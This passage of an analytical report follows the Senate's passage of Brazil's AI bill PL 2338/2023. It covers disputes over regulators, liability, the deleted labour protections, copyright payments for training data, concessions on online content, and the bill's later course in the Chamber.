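The ANPD's authority over the welfare agency is less certain. Article 47 gives the ANPD full powers over "economic activity", and deciding on benefits is a public function that does not obviously qualify. The ANPD could still audit a high-risk system and demand information from the public body that uses it. Whether it could also punish the agency matters greatly to the applicant, but is less clear from these articles.

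### The case for sectoral regulators

Businesses in several industries pushed for the sectoral model because they did not want power concentrated in a new state agency, according to Zanatta and Rielli. Senator Marcos Pontes, the committee's vice-president, was also sceptical of a single broad law. He argued in September 2024 that Anatel, Anvisa and the electoral court could each deal with AI in their own fields. His rival text, Amendment 1, would have scored risks from 1 to 5 for probability and impact. A commission of regulators, academics, businesses and civil society would have revised the scores periodically.

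The association did not oppose sectoral rules. In its 2023 study, it argued that a general law "creates space for sectoral regulation to flourish" on a common foundation, and Zanatta and Rielli repeated the point in December 2024. This position is sensible but incomplete. Anvisa knows far more about medical devices than a data protection authority does, and companies that already deal with Anvisa would not have to start again with another regulator.

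Disagreements between the ANPD and sectoral authorities are hard to resolve because article 48 requires sectoral authorities to follow the ANPD's general rules, while article 16 gives them precedence on technical and specific questions, including which uses in their markets count as high risk. People's rights to explanation and human review depend on that classification, so a sectoral authority that listed few uses as high risk would also narrow those rights. Businesses had good reasons to want expert regulators, but they also stood to benefit from regulators closer to their industry.

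### Liability and fines

The bills took quite different approaches to compensating affected people. Under PL 21/2020, the earlier bill from the Chamber, liability generally depended on fault, so a victim would have had to prove that a company had been careless with a system she could not inspect.

The May 2023 bill was much more favourable to victims. Suppliers and operators of high-risk or excessive-risk systems would be liable for harm without proof of fault, in proportion to their part in it. For other systems, the law would presume fault, and the company would have to prove that it had acted carefully. The association had welcomed the stricter rule, but Azevedo and colleagues doubted whether a scheme inspired by Europe suited Brazil, and pointed out that it still made fault the basis of liability for most systems.

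The approved text removed this automatic link between risk and liability. Consumer cases follow the Consumer Protection Code, and others follow the Civil Code and special laws, with a system's risk and autonomy among the factors to consider. Judges must reverse the burden of proof when the victim is in a weak position or the way the system works makes proof too difficult. Companies return to familiar rules, but victims of high-risk systems can be less sure which standard a court will apply.

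Regulators could also impose fines of up to R$50 million per infringement or, for private companies, up to 2% of turnover. The LGPD uses the same two figures, so companies that handle personal data already faced fines on this scale. Prado told senators that companies should not be penalized for errors they found during testing, since the purpose of a test is to find errors. The approved text largely met this concern by exempting testing before market release.

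At a May 2024 Senate hearing on PL 2628/2022, a separate bill on protecting children online, the advertisers' association called the bill's R$50 million ceiling excessive. It compared the ceiling with a limit of R$13 million under the Consumer Protection Code, according to Senado Federal's *Ata da 9ª Reunião, Extraordinária, da Comissão de Comunicação e Direito Digital* (2024). Carla Rodrigues, a coordinator at Data Privacy Brasil, also spoke at the hearing, so her testimony concerned the children's bill and not PL 2338.

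### A stronger centre

The association's proposals of September 2025 would shift power within the SIA towards the ANPD. The ANPD would have priority in opening investigations and could invite sectoral regulators to join them. It could revise those regulators' decisions on what counts as high risk, after hearing the company concerned, and would have the final administrative say on how to interpret the law. In return, it would have to hold public consultations and hearings before issuing rules.

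These changes would help people who do not know which regulator to approach, and would make it harder for one industry to obtain an unusually short high-risk list. They would also strengthen an authority with which the association has close ties. The proposed article 16 also has a drafting flaw, because it lets the ANPD revise sectoral classifications but keeps the wording that gives sectoral authorities precedence. A company that preferred the sectoral decision would cite that wording.

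The association also wanted Cade, Brazil's competition authority, to join the SIA. The Senate's text lets Cade demand access to the training data of high-risk systems when it investigates anticompetitive conduct, but does not include Cade in the SIA. Under the association's proposal, Cade and the other regulators could investigate together and examine documents and training data remotely, with safeguards for confidentiality and intellectual property.

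The association proposed that CECIA, the expert committee, have balanced representation of government, researchers, business and civil society, with attention to regional, gender and racial diversity, and that the ANPD provide it with a permanent secretariat and a budget. The Senate had written only one article on the committee and left almost everything else to regulation, so without these provisions the government could have appointed a body with little independence and no staff.

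All of this depends on the government setting up the SIA. Article 45 of the bill only authorises the executive to do so, and a later decree would name the members. The wording is probably cautious because, under article 61 of the Constitution, only the president can propose laws that create bodies in the federal administration. In 2025 the government presented its own bill on AI governance, PL 6237/2025, which lets Congress decide on the institutions without that constitutional objection.

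## The final drafts and the Senate vote

Gomes circulated a new draft on 27 November 2024, almost five months after his last one, and presented it to the committee the next day. According to the transcript in Senado Federal's *23ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), he had made the preliminary assessment optional, stopped treating large-scale use as a sign of high risk, and dropped the idea of a designated AI officer inside each company. The committee chair, Senator Carlos Viana, gave colleagues until 2 December to file amendments and scheduled the vote for 3 December.

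### What workers lost

The draft removed the rules meant to limit mass layoffs, as well as workers' right to take part in impact assessments. Gomes mentioned neither removal when he presented the draft. He spoke about workers only to announce that it added a guideline on training programmes.

Under the remaining provisions, the ANPD, the other regulators and the Ministry of Labour are to develop guidelines together, aimed at reducing job losses, improving health and safety, valuing collective bargaining and promoting training. Gomes later told the committee that these provisions only guide public policy, so employers have no new duties under them.

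Individual workers kept some protections. The high-risk list covers hiring, promotion, dismissal and performance evaluation, so if an algorithm selects a worker for dismissal, the worker can still demand an explanation and a human review. But if a company closes a call centre because a chatbot can do the work, the employees have no automated decision to contest. The deleted rules on mass layoffs dealt with that kind of harm.

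Zanatta and Rielli wrote that Gomes made these cuts at the CNI's request. That is plausible, since they also describe a dispute in which the CNI and Fiesp, the São Paulo industry federation, opposed the union confederation CUT and Fenadados, a federation of data-processing workers. But they cite no CNI document, and Gomes did not say who had asked for the cuts.

Núcleo's *How Conflicts Between the Executive and Big Techs Shaped Brazil's AI Regulation* (2024) confirms that the CNI lobbied on the bill. The development ministry told the news outlet that the CNI had taken proposals to the ministry and directly to the Senate, and that these "were not fully accepted". Neither account quotes the CNI asking for the labour cuts, so the association's claim that the CNI was responsible for them remains unconfirmed. The government may also have played a part. An opinion piece in the left-wing newspaper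 Brasil de Fato argued that the government first pressed for a more protective bill and then helped dismantle it.

Two days before Gomes presented the new draft, Brasil de Fato's *G20 e inteligência artificial no mundo do trabalho* (2024) took a position close to the unions'. It argued that protecting workers' rights required national law and collective bargaining to follow the same principles as international agreements, and that the debate on PL 2338 should consider what the G20 had agreed. Not every union saw the draft as a defeat. SEESP, the São Paulo engineers' union, wrote in its *Nota Legislativa PL 2338/2023* (2024) that the new text improved the provisions on labour rights.

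The association had made its own case earlier in the year in *IA e Direitos para quem trabalha* (2024), by Eduardo Mendonça, Júlia Mendonça, Carla Rodrigues and Zanatta. Zanatta and Rielli summarise it as arguing that AI could affect labour relations at several levels. That argument supports rules for the whole workforce as well as for individual decisions.

Senator Marcos Rogério, of the right-wing Liberal Party, tried to remove the remaining provisions too, calling them excessive bureaucracy. Gomes rejected his amendment. He also rejected amendments on the same guidelines from two senators of the governing Workers' Party (PT), Humberto Costa and Rogério Carvalho, saying that the text already gave minimum guarantees and that the executive should develop the subject further.

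### The association and ABES before the vote

On 3 December Data Privacy Brasil backed Gomes's report, while acknowledging setbacks for workers and for their right to "protection in the face of automation" under article 7 of the Constitution. It supported the text because the text was meant to balance innovation and fundamental rights and kept the risk-based approach.

The note opposed three efforts by industry to weaken the draft:

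- deleting the copyright chapter;
- exempting more stages of development and prototyping from impact assessment;
- deleting the rule that treated some content recommendation systems as high risk.

The association may also have thought that insisting on the lost labour rules would put the rest at risk, though it did not say so in its note. Other members of the Coalition were less satisfied. André Fernandes, director of a law and technology institute in Recife, told Brasil de Fato that the bill's controls were only "partially sufficient", because many matters were now covered by good practice instead of binding rules or were no longer classed as high-risk.

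ABES, the software companies' association, had published the opposite view a day earlier. It acknowledged progress since July but said the bill was still more restrictive than the European Union's AI Act (ABES, 2024). It wanted the law to cover only high-risk systems, excessive-risk systems and general-purpose models. It also objected to duties that applied to generative AI regardless of use, and proposed defining systemic risk partly by computing power, using the United States' threshold of 10^26 operations.

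To show the drawbacks of the European approach, ABES cited figures that 60% of European companies see regulation as an obstacle to investment and that 55% of small and medium-sized ones call it their biggest challenge. These figures concern regulation in general, so they are weak evidence about the AI Act. ABES's complaint about the timetable was stronger, because senators had three working days to study a heavily revised text. It warned them not to pass known flaws in the hope that the Chamber would fix them.

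### Copyright

The copyright chapter was the main industry target that survived. In the version that the committee approved, it gives authors, performers and other rights holders the following protections:

- **Disclosure:** developers must publish a summary of the protected content they used, on an easily accessible website, subject to trade secrets.
- **Objection:** rights holders can prohibit the use of their content in developing AI systems. Removing a work from a database after training does not release the company from liability for damage.
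- **Payment:** companies that use protected content to mine data or to train or develop AI must pay rights holders who live in Brazil. Holders can negotiate collectively, and the amount should take account of the company's size and the effects on competition.

Research organisations, museums, public archives, libraries and educational institutions are exempt when they have lawful access, use no more than they need and have no commercial purpose.

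ABES called these copyright rules for AI training the most restrictive in the world. It argued that Japan, Singapore, Israel and the United States had taken more flexible approaches, and that retroactive payment could force companies to "untrain" their models. It also warned that developers might avoid Brazilian material, leaving models that represented the country poorly. On 3 December, thirteen business groups, including ABES, repeated the objection in a joint letter, *Por regras equilibradas de direitos autorais e pela competitividade do Brasil* (Brasscom, 2024).

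Developers may well avoid Brazilian works, especially if they can train elsewhere. ABES also said that the draft banned data mining for commercial purposes, but in the approved text, as Zanatta and Rielli describe it, a commercial purpose only rules out the exemption. A company can still use protected works if it discloses them, respects objections and pays. How much it would pay is unknown, and ABES offered no estimate.

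Creative industries had been asking for such rules for months. In a letter dated 8 April 2024 and published by Pro-Música Brasil (2024), groups from music, film, publishing, drama and journalism asked senators to add protections for creators to the bill. The singer Marisa Monte later called for clear copyright rules, and audiovisual workers organised as the "Responsible AI Front".

By the committee vote on 5 December, Gilberto Gil, Caetano Veloso, Chico Buarque, Fernanda Torres and many others had signed the campaign's letter. Senator Randolfe Rodrigues, the government's leader in Congress, read out the names, according to the transcript in Senado Federal's *24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024). Costa compared creative work to the iron that a metalworking company has to buy, and argued that AI companies should pay for their raw material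 too.

Copyright stayed in the bill despite an amendment by Marcos Rogério that mainly sought to remove it. Zanatta and Rielli say Gomes rejected the amendment, but the official record lists it as partly accepted, along with six others on copyright. Gomes accepted one more in full. He said these changes balanced the interests of the affected sectors but did not explain what each one altered.

Marcos Rogério told the committee that he agreed creators needed protection, but he objected to putting it in the AI bill because copyright already has its own law and two laws on the same subject could conflict. He proposed an urgent bill to amend the copyright law instead and did not press his amendment. His approach would have kept the copyright rules in one law, but artists would have had to give up a chapter that was about to pass and wait for a new bill to be introduced.

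### Concessions on online content

Business won much more on the rules for online platforms. The table compares the 28 November draft with ABES's requests and the text the committee approved a week later.

| Provision | 28 November | ABES's request | 5 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content curation and recommendation systems | High risk | Delete | Deleted |
| Information integrity as a ground for adding high-risk uses (article 15) | Included | Delete the whole article, or require a specific law to add content recommendation | Ground deleted, article kept |
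| Generative AI developers' duty to reduce risks (article 31) | Included | Remove the references to information integrity and free expression | Whole article deleted |
| Information integrity in the rule on reporting serious incidents (article 42) | Included | Remove | Kept |
| Limit on regulating online content | None | Require a specific law to classify recommendation as high risk | New article 77, with a wider scope |

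The association's note places the recommendation rule in item VIII of article 14, but ABES places it in item XIII. ABES is probably right, because the approved list has twelve items and the eighth covers medical uses.

The association wanted the rule because a system built to hold people's attention can harm them. ABES thought the rule threatened free expression because a body chosen by the executive would regulate social media feeds. Gomes accepted that the entry was too generic and could harm free expression. The rule would have given regulators considerable influence over how platforms rank content, though it would not have banned feeds.

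"Information integrity" means, roughly, an environment in which people can find reliable, diverse and accurate information. Costa told the committee that the bill dealt with companies that build AI systems, not people who share false news. Later in the meeting, Marcos Rogério asked who would decide what was reliable and warned of a "ministry of truth". The definition stayed in the bill, but regulators could no longer classify additional uses of AI as high-risk on the basis of risks to information integrity, free expression, the democratic process or political pluralism.

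Deleting article 31 affected more than speech. The article would have required generative AI developers to identify and reduce foreseeable risks before selling a system, including risks to fundamental rights and the environment. The only reason Gomes gave for the deletion was that the article linked generative AI to information. He could have removed the words that made this link, as ABES had asked, and left the rest. The bill still has separate duties for general-purpose and generative systems with systemic risk.

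Article 77 came from an amendment that Senator Marcos Rogério filed on 2 December (*Emenda ao PL 2338/2023*, 2024). Under the article, only specific legislation can regulate aspects of online content that may affect freedom of expression, including AI for moderation and recommendation. Rogério based the amendment on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which allows limits on expression only if they are provided for by law, serve a legitimate aim, and are necessary and proportionate.

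His argument is stronger against letting regulators add new categories than against a list written into the bill, because the bill would itself become law. Article 77 would probably prevent a regulator from classifying recommendation systems as high-risk again without a new law.

Núcleo's *In Brazil, Proposed AI Regulation Might Compromise Fight Against Child Abuse Material* (2024) reported, citing anonymous witnesses, that Gomes had rejected this amendment but let it influence his revision of 3 December. The official log fits that account, since the amendment is not among those he accepted that day. The log lists it as accepted on 5 December.

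The same revision narrowed the ban on AI for producing child sexual abuse material. According to Núcleo, the previous draft banned systems that could enable such material, while the new one banned only those designed for it. Gomes's summary of the approved text also refers to systems with that purpose. Proving what a developer intended could be difficult when a general-purpose image generator produces illegal material.

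Evidence of lobbying by technology companies is suggestive but incomplete. Tech Policy Press' *Brazil's AI Law Faces Uncertain Future as Big Tech Warms to Trump* describes a March 2024 trip to Washington during which senators met executives from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Two of those senators later filed dozens of amendments, some with identical wording. Núcleo's Senate sources called it "common knowledge" that companies drafted amendments, but the Senate refused to release its visitor lists for 3 to 5 December.

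### Support from banks and industry

Business groups were divided. When Gomes presented his final text on 5 December, he thanked the banking federation Febraban, the health confederation CNSaúde, Fiesp, broadcasters and the Coalition for their support. ABES had called that week for more work before any vote. Banks may have found the bill easier to accept because the Central Bank would keep its role and credit scoring was no longer on the high-risk list.

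Gomes also thanked the CNI, which he said had indicated agreement with the text and made recommendations. Only days earlier, Brasil de Fato had named the CNI, along with Google and Meta, as a source of resistance, and Zanatta and Rielli do not include it in their list of supporters. The late changes may have won it over, or Gomes may have overstated its support. Gomes did reject an amendment that would have given employers' confederations, such as the CNI, seats in the SIA.

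### The votes of 5 and 10 December

The committee postponed its vote from 3 to 5 December, then approved the report in a symbolic vote, in which the chair declares the result without counting individual votes. Zanatta and Rielli call the approval unanimous, and Viana announced a consensus. Just before the vote, Viana said that only people who manipulate fake news fail to defend information integrity, although much of the concept's practical effect had just been removed from the text being voted on.

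Gomes accepted 84 amendments in full or in part. The official list of 5 December has 27 accepted in full and 58 in part, but amendment 183 appears in both groups. Covington's *Key Votes Expected on Brazil's Artificial Intelligence Legal Framework* (2024) gives 85, which is the total when that amendment is counted twice. Correio Braziliense (2024) gives 49 out of almost 200, which matches the first list, of 28 November (26 in full and 23 in part), and was probably out of date.

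The association welcomed the committee's text "very positively" and urged senators to pass it without further setbacks, although it listed the changes on online content among the possible setbacks. It also pointed to more than 35,000 expressions of support on Congress's online portal. People choose whether to take part, so the figure measures mobilisation more than public opinion.

PT senators had said they would use the plenary to reopen the concessions on online content. Senado Federal's *179ª Sessão Deliberativa Ordinária* (2024) records that artists including Paula Fernandes, Marina Sena and Paulo Betti watched from the gallery on 10 December. The PT, the Liberal Party and the Progressives each requested a separate vote on an amendment, but all three withdrew their requests.

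Senator Esperidião Amin withdrew 14 of the 45 plenary amendments, and Gomes recommended rejecting the other 31. The Senate then approved the bill. The Senado Federal log records no vote totals, which suggests another symbolic vote, but it lists Senators Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta as opposing the bill.

Paula Guedes, speaking for the Coalition, told Brasil de Fato that the text guaranteed a minimum of safety and that the Chamber should consider further amendments.

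### The bill in the Chamber

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025, and a special committee began work on it on 20 May. Technology companies' lobbyists visited the Chamber at least 83 times between then and October, according to Aos Fatos' *How Big Tech Lobbying Shaped Brazilian Lawmakers' Positions on AI Rules* (2026). The fact-checking outlet found that committee members acted in the companies' favour after meeting their representatives. The lobbying may have influenced these deputies, but some may already have agreed with the companies.

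The Rio Times reported that copyright became the most contentious issue in the Chamber of Deputies. Technology companies warned that the payment rules could drive model training abroad and undermine R$23 billion in government AI investment and data centre incentives. Creators answered that without enforceable payment, AI companies would profit from their work without compensating them. The bill was still before the Chamber in June 2026, when deputies postponed it.
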